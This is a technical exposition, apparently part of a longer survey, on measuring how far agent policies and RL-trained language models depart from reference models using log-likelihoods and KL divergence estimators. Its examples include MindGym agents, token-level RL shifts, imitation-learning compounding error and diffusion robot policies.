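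An agent this repetitive can score well because the reference network conditions on the agent's own history. Each time the agent repeats a door, that door becomes more probable on the next round, and after twenty repetitions it is the best prediction. The replay experiment, which imposed trajectories sampled from the reference network, gives some evidence of the size of this effect. In the planning task, DeepSeek with its full history scored −0.396 when its own choices took effect and −0.927 when it had to respond to the imposed history. Across the four replayed tasks, the best constant policy scored −1.28 on imposed histories, while a sample from the reference network scored −0.69.

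Subtracting the entropy doesn't remove this problem. A constant policy has zero entropy, so its divergence is its score with the sign reversed, and both depend on how far the reference network has adapted to the repetition. The 0.297 nats of MindGym's constant policies therefore measures their distance from people who have so far behaved in the same repetitive way.

### Recovering the policy's probabilities

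The score requires only the actions the policy took, but the policy's entropy also depends on the probabilities of the actions it could have taken instead. The original MindGym runs did not store these probabilities, so Cao and colleagues sent each saved request to the model again, with the same context and settings, and asked for the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. They added up the probabilities of tokens that stood for the same action and rescaled the totals over the legal actions, which gave them distributions for 180,244 decisions. This method worked because the models answered without written reasoning and each action was a single token. Cao and colleagues had to leave out three tasks with longer action labels.

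There are two simple ways to estimate the divergence from these distributions. The *plug-in* estimate negates the score and subtracts the entropy of the recovered distributions. The *sample-based* estimate takes the average log-probability that the recovered distributions give to the actions the agent took, and subtracts the score. Both are correct on average if the agent sampled its actions from the recovered distributions.

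The two estimates go wrong in different ways if that condition fails. Suppose an agent always takes its most probable action, but a researcher recovers its action probabilities as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the reference model's. The true divergence is 0.357. The sample-based estimate is log 0.7 − log 0.7 = 0, which misses the departure completely. The plug-in estimate is 0.357 − 0.802 = −0.445. A divergence can't be negative, so this error is at least detectable. In general, the sample-based estimate is too low by the divergence of the true policy from the recovered one, and the plug-in estimate is off by the difference between their entropies.

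Calculating both is therefore a useful check. In MindGym they agreed to within 0.05 nats in 18 of 20 tasks for Qwen and 16 of 20 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's probabilities came from a copy of the same model version run by another provider. Averaged over tasks, the two estimates of a change in divergence could still differ by about 0.03 nats, which is as large as most of the divergence changes in the memory experiment but well below the entropy changes of 0.10 to 0.19.

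Participants' action probabilities also can't be observed, so Cao and colleagues used the reference network's own entropy on human histories instead. The resulting gap was −0.002 nats, close to the zero expected of a well-calibrated network.

The score for GPT-5.6 Luna could not be split because the interface returned no log-probabilities. Even when an interface does return them, hidden reasoning can make them a poor guide to the policy's entropy. Suppose a model reasons its way to "left" on half of its attempts and to "right" on the other half, and states each conclusion with near certainty. Given one chain of reasoning, the entropy of the answer is close to 0, but the entropy of the policy is 0.69 nats. A researcher who calculated entropy from the answer token's probabilities would therefore overstate the plug-in divergence by about 0.69 nats.

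Repeating the request many times and counting the answers avoids this problem and works with closed models. But repeating every decision in the MindGym analysis 50 times would take nine million calls. Small samples also make a policy look more predictable than it is. If a policy regularly uses three options, the entropy estimated from 50 repetitions is about 0.02 nats too low on average, which matters when the effects being studied are about that size.

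### Estimating the divergence between language models

When the output is free text, nobody can list all the possible responses, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples and the probabilities both models give those samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compare several estimators in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. They use a version of GPT-2 they had trained to write positive film reviews, with the model before that training as the reference.

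The plain estimator averages the log-likelihood ratio over sampled responses. It is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. In the three-option example, a uniform policy's log-ratios are −0.74, 0.51 and 1.20, which average 0.32, but a single sample gives a negative value a third of the time.

A popular variant, which John Schulman described in 2020, adds p/π − 1 to each log-ratio. The added quantity averages zero if the policy gives some probability to everything the reference model could produce, and it makes every term non-negative. In the example, the three terms become 0.36, 0.11 and 0.50, which still average 0.32 but vary much less.

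The variant can be badly wrong when the policy rarely does something that the reference model often does. Suppose demonstrators turn left and right equally often, and the policy turns right once in 10,000 junctions. The true divergence is 0.69. Each left turn contributes 0.19 to the estimate, and each right turn contributes about 4,990. A sample of a few hundred junctions will usually contain no right turn, so the estimate will be 0.19 and nothing in the sample will show that it is wrong. The plain estimator would give 0.69 from the same sample.

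Amini and colleagues saw this kind of instability in an experiment where the divergence was 6.76 nats per response. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the plain estimator averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's variant averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the variant's spread to rare negative reviews to which the original model assigned much higher probability than the trained model did, and its bias to numerical instability.

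They recommend a third estimator, which calculates the exact divergence between the two models' complete next-token distributions at every token of a sampled response and adds these up. In the three-option example it gives 0.32 on every sample. It can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's. In the experiment its standard deviation was 0.11, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples would give. But it requires complete distributions from both models, and many commercial interfaces return probabilities for at most a few tokens.

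All of this assumes that the samples come from the policy under study. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for Schulman's variant, tokens from any other source still produce a non-negative number, but that number does not estimate either model's divergence from the other. Applying the formula to stored rollouts from an earlier version of the policy would therefore give a plausible figure with no clear meaning.

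### Working from samples alone

Sometimes the policy's probabilities are unavailable, as with diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Researchers usually judge these models by the perplexity of their samples under GPT-2. The entropy of long sequences can't be calculated directly from the samples. Franca and Tong consider a typical set of 1,024 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. Almost every text is different, so counting repeats gives an entropy of log 1,024, or 6.9 nats per text, whether the model can produce a few thousand texts or billions.

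The usual substitute, which *ConvergeFlow* also describes, is the variety of tokens within each text. Franca and Tong built a generator that scores well on this measure by cycling through the 400 most common tokens in a fixed order. Its token variety is 5.93 nats, higher than real text's 5.48. Its perplexity is 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than that of ten of the eleven trained diffusion models they tested. Yet it produces the same meaningless sequence every time, so its true entropy is zero and its divergence from GPT-2 is the full 2.98 nats per token. An agent that draws from four decks in a fixed rotation would pass the same kind of check because it uses every deck equally, even though its choices are perfectly predictable.

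Comparing the outputs at each position across many samples would detect this generator, because every text has the same token in the same place. This comparison gives an upper limit on the entropy, but it misses dependence between positions, so it would not detect a second generator that fills half a text at random and copies it into the other half.

Another approach is to compare policies at the same level of randomness. Language models have a *temperature* setting, and lowering it makes their choices more predictable. In the three-option example, halving the temperature of an exact copy of the demonstrators changes its probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The score improves from −0.80 to −0.49, even though the divergence from the demonstrators rises from 0 to 0.13. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) found that temperature changes of 0.1 or less could reverse the perplexity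 ranking of three diffusion language models without obviously damaging the text.

Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each model at a range of temperatures and comparing perplexities where the entropies match. By the identity, two policies with equal entropy differ in score only by the difference in their divergences, and a policy with both a better score and a higher entropy must be closer to the reference model. In their own comparison, one model did best at the entropy of natural text and another at the perplexity of natural text, so no model was best overall. They measured entropy by token variety within a text, which makes the comparison valid only if that measure ranks the models as their true entropies would. The 400-token generator shows that the two rankings can differ. For agents with a short list of actions, repeated sampling is a more reliable way to match entropies.

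Subtracting the scores that two reference models give the same rollouts cancels the policy's entropy, so there is no need to estimate it. The difference depends only on the policy's divergences from the two models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use this cancellation to explain why likelihood ratios work well for detecting unfamiliar images. If a model of expert players gives a policy's games an average of −1.2 nats per move and a model of novices gives them −1.5, the policy is 0.3 nats per move closer to the experts, however random its play, but its distance from either group remains unknown.

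There is also a limit to what recordings can establish without a fitted model. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that if one distribution is known exactly and the other only through N samples, no method can guarantee with high confidence, without further assumptions, that the divergence is much larger than the logarithm of N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a similar limit when both distributions are known only through samples. For 500 recorded demonstrations, the logarithm is 6.2 nats per rollout, or 0.06 nats per decision over 100 decisions. The MindGym agents' estimated divergences were higher, between 0.14 and 0.24 nats per decision. Estimates this high are possible because the reference network gives a probability to every action after every history, including histories that nobody recorded, and they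 are only as reliable as those probabilities.

Finally, researchers can let the reference model act and compare its rollouts with the policy's. In the three-option example, a faithful copy of the demonstrators should score about −0.80, so an average of −0.40 is as much a sign of departure as one of −1.40. The comparison can also use features of behaviour that the score averages away, such as how often a player switches decks. Whether a single trajectory can be tested by its score is a separate question that involves the statistical concept of typical sets.

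Cao and colleagues used the reference network to simulate 10,000 experiments for each agent design in nine tasks and checked 44 such features. Without memory, 53% of the agents' values fell within the central 95% of the simulations. With the full history, only 34% did, mostly because the agents repeated themselves too much. Yet the full-history design also had the lowest estimated divergence for both DeepSeek and Qwen. The two analyses cover different sets of tasks, which may explain part of the conflict. Another likely reason is that the divergence at each decision takes the agent's past repetition as given, whereas a count of repeated choices includes all the repetition in the run.

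## Single actions and whole trajectories

Suppose demonstrators turn left at half of all junctions and a policy turns left at 66% of them. The policy's KL divergence from the demonstrators is about 0.05 nats per junction, and someone who watched it pass ten junctions would probably notice nothing. But over 1,000 junctions the divergence adds up to about 50 nats, so a typical sequence of the policy's turns is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under the policy as under a model of the demonstrators.

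Small differences between policies are easier to detect in long rollouts, because the total difference grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. After ten junctions, the log-likelihood ratio in this example averages 0.5 nats with a standard deviation of 1.0, and it favours the wrong policy in nearly a quarter of rollouts. After 1,000 junctions, it averages 52 nats with a standard deviation of 10. But any lasting difference between two policies will produce a large total in a long enough run, so a large total is not evidence of a large change in behaviour at any one step.

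### Sums, means, minima and windows

Suppose three policies each lose 50 nats over 1,000 decisions, compared with what demonstrators usually score.

| Policy | Sum | Mean | Worst decision | Worst run of 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight bias throughout | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| One strange spell of 50 decisions | 50 | 0.05 | 1 | 50 |
| Five very unlikely actions, far apart | 50 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |

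The sum and the mean are the same for all three policies. The worst decision identifies the policy with five very unlikely actions, and the 50-decision window identifies the one with a strange spell, such as a robot circling the same room. The slight bias is detectable only in the sum or the mean over many decisions.

Summed log-likelihoods are hard to compare between long and short rollouts, just as they are between long and short commands. The mean corrects for length but dilutes rare events. An action that lowers the sum by an extra 10 nats lowers the mean by 0.1 nats in a rollout of 100 decisions and by 0.001 nats in one of 10,000.

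The minimum isn't diluted this way, but it falls by chance as rollouts get longer. If demonstrators take some action once in 1,000 decisions, 63% of their 1,000-decision rollouts will contain it. Windows have the same problem because a long rollout contains many of them. Choosing their width also means guessing how long the strange behaviour will last. Both measures can be compared fairly with the lowest value in held-out demonstrations of the same length.

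### Nats as numbers of samples

A researcher can also use the divergence to estimate how many samples from the reference model it would take to imitate the policy. If a policy produces only one in every 1,000 of the reference model's equally likely rollouts, its divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. It would take about 1,000 samples from the reference model to get one of those rollouts.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a general version of this in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another, by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two. If the divergence is L nats, about e^L samples are necessary and sufficient, provided the log of this ratio usually stays close to its average. In the junction example, importance sampling needs about e^52 samples, to within a few factors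 of e^10.

If the condition on the log-ratio fails, the divergence can greatly underestimate the number of samples needed. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the demonstrators in 90% of its rollouts, and in the other 10% does something to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a billion. The divergence is only 1.7 nats, which corresponds to about six samples. That is enough to reproduce the ordinary behaviour, but reproducing the rare behaviour in the right proportion would take about 100 million.

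Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, give a bound that allows for such cases. They consider choosing one of n reference samples so that the choice follows the target distribution, with an error of at most ε in the probability of any event. If the divergence is L nats, roughly e^(L/ε) samples are enough, and in the worst cases nearly that many are necessary. For L = 1.7 and ε = 0.1, that is tens of millions of samples. For a single event, such as a crash, the relevant L is the divergence of the policy's crashing rollouts alone. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines the result for this case.

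All of these numbers are about reproducing the policy's behaviour, which is different from solving its task. Suppose a policy always succeeds and has a divergence of 50 nats from a reference model that succeeds in 5% of its rollouts. This divergence is exactly the sum of −log 0.05, or about 3 nats, for success itself and about 47 nats for how the policy's solutions differ from the reference model's successful ones. The reference model would need about 20 attempts to find a solution, but about 5 × 10²¹ to produce the policy's particular solutions. A base model may therefore solve a task easily by another route, even though it would practically never produce the trained model's trajectory.

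### Plausible commands in improbable trajectories

Zhu and colleagues measured both single actions and whole trajectories. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multi-turn tasks, including Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic command-line tasks with a limit of 50 turns.

On Terminal-Bench, the trained agent's actions had an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20 nats under the base model, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions. These are probably totals per action, although the paper labels them "per-token". The two distributions overlapped substantially, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the trained agent's single actions remain plausible under the base model. Over whole successful trajectories, however, the cumulative log-likelihood ratio reached about 228 nats for the trained agent, against 26 for the base model.

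They infer from this that reinforcement learning may make a model more reliable at composing plausible actions into long trajectories. They suggest this could explain why their trained agents solved more tasks than the base models, even with as many as 128 attempts each.

The two measurements cover different text, though, because only the ratio includes the model's reasoning. Even a small change in writing style would produce a large total. If the agent wrote 200 tokens of reasoning per turn and each token had a log-likelihood ratio of 0.02 nats, 50 turns would add 200 nats without any change in the commands.

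The action scores also don't show that the commands stayed close to the base model's. By the identity in the previous section, 12.20 nats is the entropy of the agent's actions plus their divergence from the base model. If the entropy is 10 nats, the divergence is about 2 nats per action. If training made the commands more predictable and the entropy fell to 6 nats, the divergence is about 6 nats per action, and 40 turns would produce the whole 228 nats with no contribution from the reasoning.

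The 26 nats for the base model's own trajectories are also puzzling. Averaged over all the base model's trajectories, the log-likelihood ratio of the trained model to the base model can't be positive, because it is the negative of a divergence. Averaging over only the successful trajectories can raise it, but for any one task this average can't exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's success rate to the base model's. If the base model succeeds once in 128 attempts, that limit is at most 4.9 nats.

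The sampling settings may explain the excess. Zhu and colleagues ran both models at a temperature of 0.6 and left out the least likely tokens, so the agents chose the most probable tokens more often than the models' ordinary probabilities imply. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. When tokens are sampled from the base model at a temperature of 1, the log-ratio averages −0.028 nats per token. At a temperature of 0.6, it averages +0.028, which adds up to 26 nats after about 930 tokens. If the researchers calculated the probabilities at a temperature of 1, the same effect probably inflates the 228 as well.

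Length is a less likely explanation for the gap. Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories from the two models on the same task whose token counts differed by at most 10%. The difference in cumulative ratio was 185.9 nats over 193 pairs on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 nats over 283 pairs on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. Both confidence intervals lie above zero. But the token counts include the reasoning, so a change in its style could still contribute to the gap. With at most 24 turns per trajectory, the BFCL gap is at least about 34 nats per turn, almost three times the average total for a terminal command. Much of that gap probably comes from the reasoning, unless function calls are far less predictable than terminal commands.

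The study's other experiments give better evidence that the agents' decisions changed. The researchers gave both models the same intermediate states in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid, and in a multi-turn coding task. The trained model's next action was better than the other model's in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of coding states. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. The trained model also finished the task more often after an inserted mistake, in 51.3% of cases compared with 38.6% in FrozenLake, and 38.5% compared with 22.9% in coding.

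This advantage depended on having enough turns. With eight attempts at each FrozenLake task, the smaller model solved 72.4% of tasks after training and 61.6% before. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 28.7% after training and 30.3% before. Better recovery from mistakes would explain this pattern and could also contribute to the trajectory total, but the likelihoods alone can't distinguish better recovery from a change in style.

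The figure of 228 nats also cannot explain why the base model failed where the trained agent succeeded. Converted to a number of samples, it is about 10⁹⁹ attempts, yet the base model did complete some of the tasks. The relevant quantity is the total probability the base model gives to all successful trajectories, which repeated attempts estimate more directly than the likelihood of the trained agent's particular solutions does.

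### Where in a response the shift sits

Several studies have located the differences between trained and base models token by token. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took solutions that two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B had written to competition mathematics problems. At every position, they gave the trained model and the base model the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a fairly restrictive recipe, and the other with DAPO, which has no penalty for departing from the base model and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens.

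The two models agreed almost exactly at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response and rose again slightly towards the end, though individual responses varied widely.

Meng and colleagues then looked at positions where the difference was large. The trained model's most probable token had a probability below 0.01 in the base model at about 5% of these positions under DAPO and at almost none under SimpleRL. The token was already among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL, so training mostly changed which of several likely tokens came first.

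The rare exceptions can still add a lot to a response's total negative log-likelihood under the base model. In a response with 280 high-divergence positions, 5% would be 14 tokens. If the trained model chose its top token at each of them, those 14 alone would add more than 64 nats. The study's measure partly obscures this because it is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that cannot exceed 0.69 nats. If the trained model is certain of a token, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.67 when the base model gives that token a probability of 0.01, and 0.69 when it gives one in a million. The corresponding KL divergences are 4.6 and 13.8. Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore good for counting the positions that changed, but it does little to show which of them dominate a trajectory's log-likelihood.

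*What Broke & Why* (2026) measures the concentration in log-probability instead. On mathematical text, the 5% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write accounted for 49.9% of the total change, and the least certain 10% for 70.3%. In a 1,000-token response with the same concentration and a total change of 50 nats, the average change would be 0.05 nats per token, but the 50 least certain tokens would average 0.5 and the others 0.026.

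This sparsity depends on the training method. Meng and colleagues found much broader differences after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares reinforcement learning methods and finds that models trained with the widely used GRPO stay close to the base model at most positions, while models trained with RLRT diverge strongly at far more positions.

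In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that the KL divergence between trained and base models peaked at the first two tokens of the response and stayed small afterwards. In Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of opening with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, an increase of 1.5 nats in log-probability. In Qwen3-14B, it raised the probability of opening with "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58, an increase of 2.7 nats.

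The tokens with the largest shifts may contribute less to the total than the many later tokens with small ones. A later difference of only 0.001 nats per token would add 4.1 nats over the 4,096 measured positions, more than either of those increases. A graph of divergence by position can therefore peak sharply at the start even when most of the total comes from the nearly flat remainder.

### Small changes with large effects

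The opening tokens account for only a few nats, but they have a large effect on accuracy. When Wang and colleagues gave the base Olmo model the "Okay" opening, its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. They also had one model begin each response and the other continue it. The base model scored 77.7% when continuing the trained model's openings, while the trained model scored only 43.7% when continuing the base model's.

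On harder problems, the opening accounts for less of the gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. They then used the trained model's preferred token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' first choices differed, and let the base model sample the rest. This raised accuracy to 18.4% and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

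Those few tokens also nearly doubled the length of the responses, from an average of 3,248 tokens for the base model alone to 6,217 for the mixed responses, although the base model wrote 96% of each mixed response. Once a borrowed token is part of the history, the base model may assign a fairly high probability to everything that follows. The trajectory's log-likelihood then falls at the token that redirected the response and can look normal for thousands of tokens afterwards, even if the base model would seldom have written such a passage on its own.

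Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between the base model and the trained SimpleRL model in both directions. On the AIME 2024 problems, inserting about 38 tokens per response from the trained model was enough to raise the base model's score from 8% to 25%, the trained model's level. Inserting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the trained model's responses removed the gain, though most of those tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

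*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment. Both models always chose their most probable token, and the researchers replaced the base model's choice with the trained model's almost wherever the two disagreed. The result matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but this match tells us little because the procedure nearly reproduces the trained model's output by construction. The more useful finding is that the models disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and that the trained model's choice was on average about second in the base model's ranking.

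Large changes in log-likelihood can also have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues supplied "Okay" to the Olmo model directly after the prompt, without the full stop and blank line. The base model gives this opening a probability of about 0.000013, some 9 nats less than the full version, yet accuracy was 74.9%, against 76.9% with the full version. When they retrained the model on text in which "chicken" replaced "okay", the probability of "Okay" after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about one in two million, a drop of 12.6 nats, but the opening still worked when they supplied it.

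These results have limits. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and their main models had been trained on synthetic reasoning texts that often begin with the same few words. Most of the token-level measurements come from single answers to mathematics problems, and *What Broke & Why* leaves the corresponding map for tool-using agents to future work. But the results are enough to show that a trajectory's total may not reveal where the policy changed, whether the change was in its decisions or its punctuation, and whether it affected the outcome.

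## Unfamiliar situations and familiar actions

The score measures how usual an action is given the situation, but it has no term for how usual the situation is. A policy can therefore score well in a situation no demonstrator reached, as long as the reference model assigns high likelihood to people acting the same way there.

In this example, a driving policy is learned from recordings of commuters in dry weather, and a reference model is fitted to the same recordings. The probabilities below are invented, but plausible for a model that has learned about lanes and traffic and has no data on deep water.

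| Situation | Action | Probability | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light (familiar) | Stops (familiar) | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Red light (familiar) | Drives through (unfamiliar) | 0.002 | −6.2 |
| Flooded road (unfamiliar) | Keeps driving at 50 km/h (familiar) | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Flooded road (unfamiliar) | Reverses to the last junction (unfamiliar) | 0.001 | −6.9 |

The car that runs the red light gets a low score, as it should. But the car that drives into the flood gets an ordinary score, and the car that backs away from the flood gets the lowest.

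A term for the observation would separate the flood from the red light. One option, which follows the chain rule, is the probability of each observation given everything before it. This is very low when water first comes into view, but then rises because each image of water is easy to predict from the last. Another option is how common the observation is among all the recorded ones, regardless of what came before. By this measure, the flood stays unusual for as long as the car is in it. Either term can also fall through bad luck, and neither indicates whether reversing was wise.

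### Compounding error

A policy's own mistakes can also take it into unfamiliar situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε in the demonstrators' situations, and each of T decisions can cost at most 1, the extra cost is at most T²ε. This bound grows with the square of the task's length.

The square arises because one mistake can cause many more. If a policy errs once in 1,000 decisions in familiar situations and always recovers at once, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 decisions. If instead its first mistake leads to a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and every later action is also wrong, it makes 4.9 mistakes on average in 100 decisions. In 200 decisions it makes 18.8, nearly four times as many.

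Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some problems the loss in performance does grow with the square of the task's length. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. If the policy's error rate is then low in the situations it reaches, and a single mistake is easy to recover from, the loss grows only in proportion to the length.

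One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Training on more human laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were so alike that they contained little about recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, and it had not learned how to get free because the planner had never been in that position.

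A reference model fitted to the planner's games would have the same gap in its data. If it extrapolated as the imitator did, it would give a high probability to every button press that kept Mario stuck running into the obstacle. Whenever a policy and its reference model learn from the same demonstrations, they may share errors.

Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the gap between training and execution error is at most quadratic in discrete settings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially, even if the physical system is stable, because of feedback between the system and an imperfect policy. If each slightly wrong correction enlarges a deviation by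 10%, 0.1 millimetres becomes about 12 millimetres after 50 steps. The same paper gives preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage avoids the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets, so low imitation error does not guarantee it.

Imitators can go wrong for reasons other than compounding error. Robot policies often predict a series of movements and carry out several before taking a new observation. A common explanation for why this helps is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, using policies that received only the last two observations. Taking a new observation after every movement worked best when the demonstrator was a program that reacted only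 to the present scene, but carrying out longer series helped when the demonstrations also depended on earlier events, as human ones do. In the only task where they directly compared measures against compounding error with a change of demonstrator, the measures had a much smaller effect.

This finding also matters for scoring, because a policy's score depends on how much history the reference model receives. Suppose demonstrators hold a cup still for 19 frames and lift it on the twentieth. A model that receives only the current frame can't distinguish the first frame of the pause from the last, so it gives staying still a probability of 0.95 throughout. A robot that never lifts the cup would then get an almost perfect score of −0.05 nats per decision. A model that receives a longer history could learn that demonstrators never pause for 200 frames.

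### Extrapolation by the reference model

Fitting constrains the reference model's probabilities only on the histories in the recordings, and the model has to extrapolate elsewhere. Two networks might predict held-out recordings of commuters equally well, but one might assign a probability of 0.3 to reversing away from the flood and the other 0.001, a difference of 5.7 nats in log probability. The held-out recordings contain no floods, so they can't show which network is closer to what people would do.

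MindGym's balloon task is a real example. People and the reference network both attempted about 37 pumps per balloon, whereas the language-model agents averaged 1.5 to 5.3, depending on the model and its memory. In a card game where people turned over about five cards per round, the agents averaged 0.6 to 1.8. By the middle of a run, the network was therefore scoring decisions that followed many very cautious rounds. The checks described earlier, on held-out people and on the network's own runs, include few such histories.

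Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are extrapolations, and write that collecting human responses to histories generated by the agents would be a more direct test. For example, an agent could play 20 balloons, cashing in each one after two pumps, and a participant could then take over. The researchers could compare the participant's choice with the network's prediction. This resembles DAgger, which also asks the expert about situations that the learner reached. One weakness is that participants would be continuing a history that they would probably never have produced. Cao and colleagues raise the same objection to replaying human transcripts to language models.

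A less demanding check is to fit several reference models from different random starting points and compare their probabilities. Disagreement would show which decisions have unreliable scores, though the models could also agree and be wrong. Xu and colleagues note that such ensembles have long been a standard way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but that training and running several large networks takes a lot of compute. MindGym's networks are small enough for the extra compute to be minor.

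A researcher could also stop scoring decisions once a history becomes too unfamiliar, and report how many decisions this excluded. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a similar idea, in which an imitator may stop partway through a trajectory if the environment has changed since the demonstrations.

### Imposed histories and the agents' own

MindGym's replay experiment gives some evidence of how much the history affects the score. It consists of 160 matched pairs of runs, with four memory designs and five random seeds for each task and language model. In the runs with an imposed, human-like history, the agent's memory recorded the imposed actions as its own, although the agent had proposed a different action about half the time.

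Agents scored higher on their own histories than on the imposed ones in 31 of the 32 combinations of task, model and memory design, even though their own histories resemble the human data less. The average score was −0.59 nats per decision on their own histories and −0.86 on the imposed ones. One likely reason is the effect of repetition described earlier, which imposed actions interrupt.

The experiment is less informative about which memory design is best. In each of the four cases where the top design changed between conditions, the two best designs were less than 0.01 nats apart in at least one condition, so small random differences could easily have changed which design scored highest. For example, with DeepSeek in the Iowa gambling task, all four designs scored between −0.756 and −0.736 on the imposed histories.

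Memory improved the score by 0.389 nats on average under replay and by 0.265 when the agents' choices took effect. The 95% interval for the difference between these improvements runs from −0.117 to 0.519, so the data do not establish that replay exaggerates the benefit of memory.

### Memorised movements in unfamiliar scenes

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, found an extreme case of familiar actions in unfamiliar situations. They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in different, evenly spaced positions that left an empty square in the middle. They then put the cup between the training positions, moved it slowly through the empty square, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added distracting objects and gave the policy images of a cat and a dog.

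In every test, the policy reproduced one of the recorded movements almost exactly. If it had learned how movements should vary with the cup's position, it would have blended neighbouring demonstrations when the cup was between them, and its movements should have become erratic when the images had nothing to do with cups. For those images, it instead fell back on one or two particular recordings.

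He and colleagues measured this with a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest recorded movement) / (distance from that recording to the second-nearest)

An exact repeat of a recording has a similarity of 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings has a similarity of 0.5. If the robot's path is on average 1 millimetre from one recording, which is 40 millimetres from the next, the similarity is 0.975. The similarity depends only on the movements, so a high value does not mean that the robot grasped anything. In the tests with distractors, the similarity stayed close to 1.

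Scoring these movements by likelihood would give an arbitrary result. A model that ignored the images would give them a high likelihood, because they are in the demonstrations. A second diffusion policy fitted to the same 30 recordings would probably also produce a recorded movement when shown a dog. The likelihood would be high if it produced the same movement and very low if it produced a different one. No demonstration shows what a person does with a cup when the cameras show a dog, so nothing in the data favours either result.

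The researchers built a simpler policy based on this finding. It converts the current images and the arm's position into a short code, looks up the nearest code in the demonstrations, and plays the movement stored with it. On relatively small datasets it performed as well as the diffusion policy, using 0.34% of the inference time. It also raises a flag when the nearest code is too far away. The flag depends on the situation, so a picture of a dog can trigger it even though the movement that follows is familiar.

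These results come from a small dataset with a single demonstration per position. In a simpler test, the researchers trained a large diffusion model on points from a star-shaped curve. The model reproduced the training points when there were 20 of them, but learned the whole star when there were 100,000. They suggest that, as their datasets grow, diffusion policies may start to generalise across movements in the same way.

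### Scoring observations to predict failure

Robot engineers have tried to detect failures by scoring what the robot observes. Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect does this without examples of failure. Its density scores use only the two most recent observations, which consist of image features and the robot's state.

The first density score, lopO, is the log-likelihood of the observation under a flow model. The second, logpZO, is the noise-space likelihood described earlier. The flow model estimates in a single step the noise that corresponds to the observation, and the score is based on the squared length of that noise.

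The training formula suggests that logpZO, in its one-step form, is closer to a reconstruction error than to a likelihood. The flow model learns to predict the difference between a random noise vector and an observation, from a point on the line between them. At the start of the line, the network receives only the observation, which carries no information about the noise, so its best prediction under the usual squared-error training is the average noise, which is zero, minus the observation. Adding the observation back should therefore give a result close to zero for a familiar observation. A large result means that the network failed to reproduce its input.

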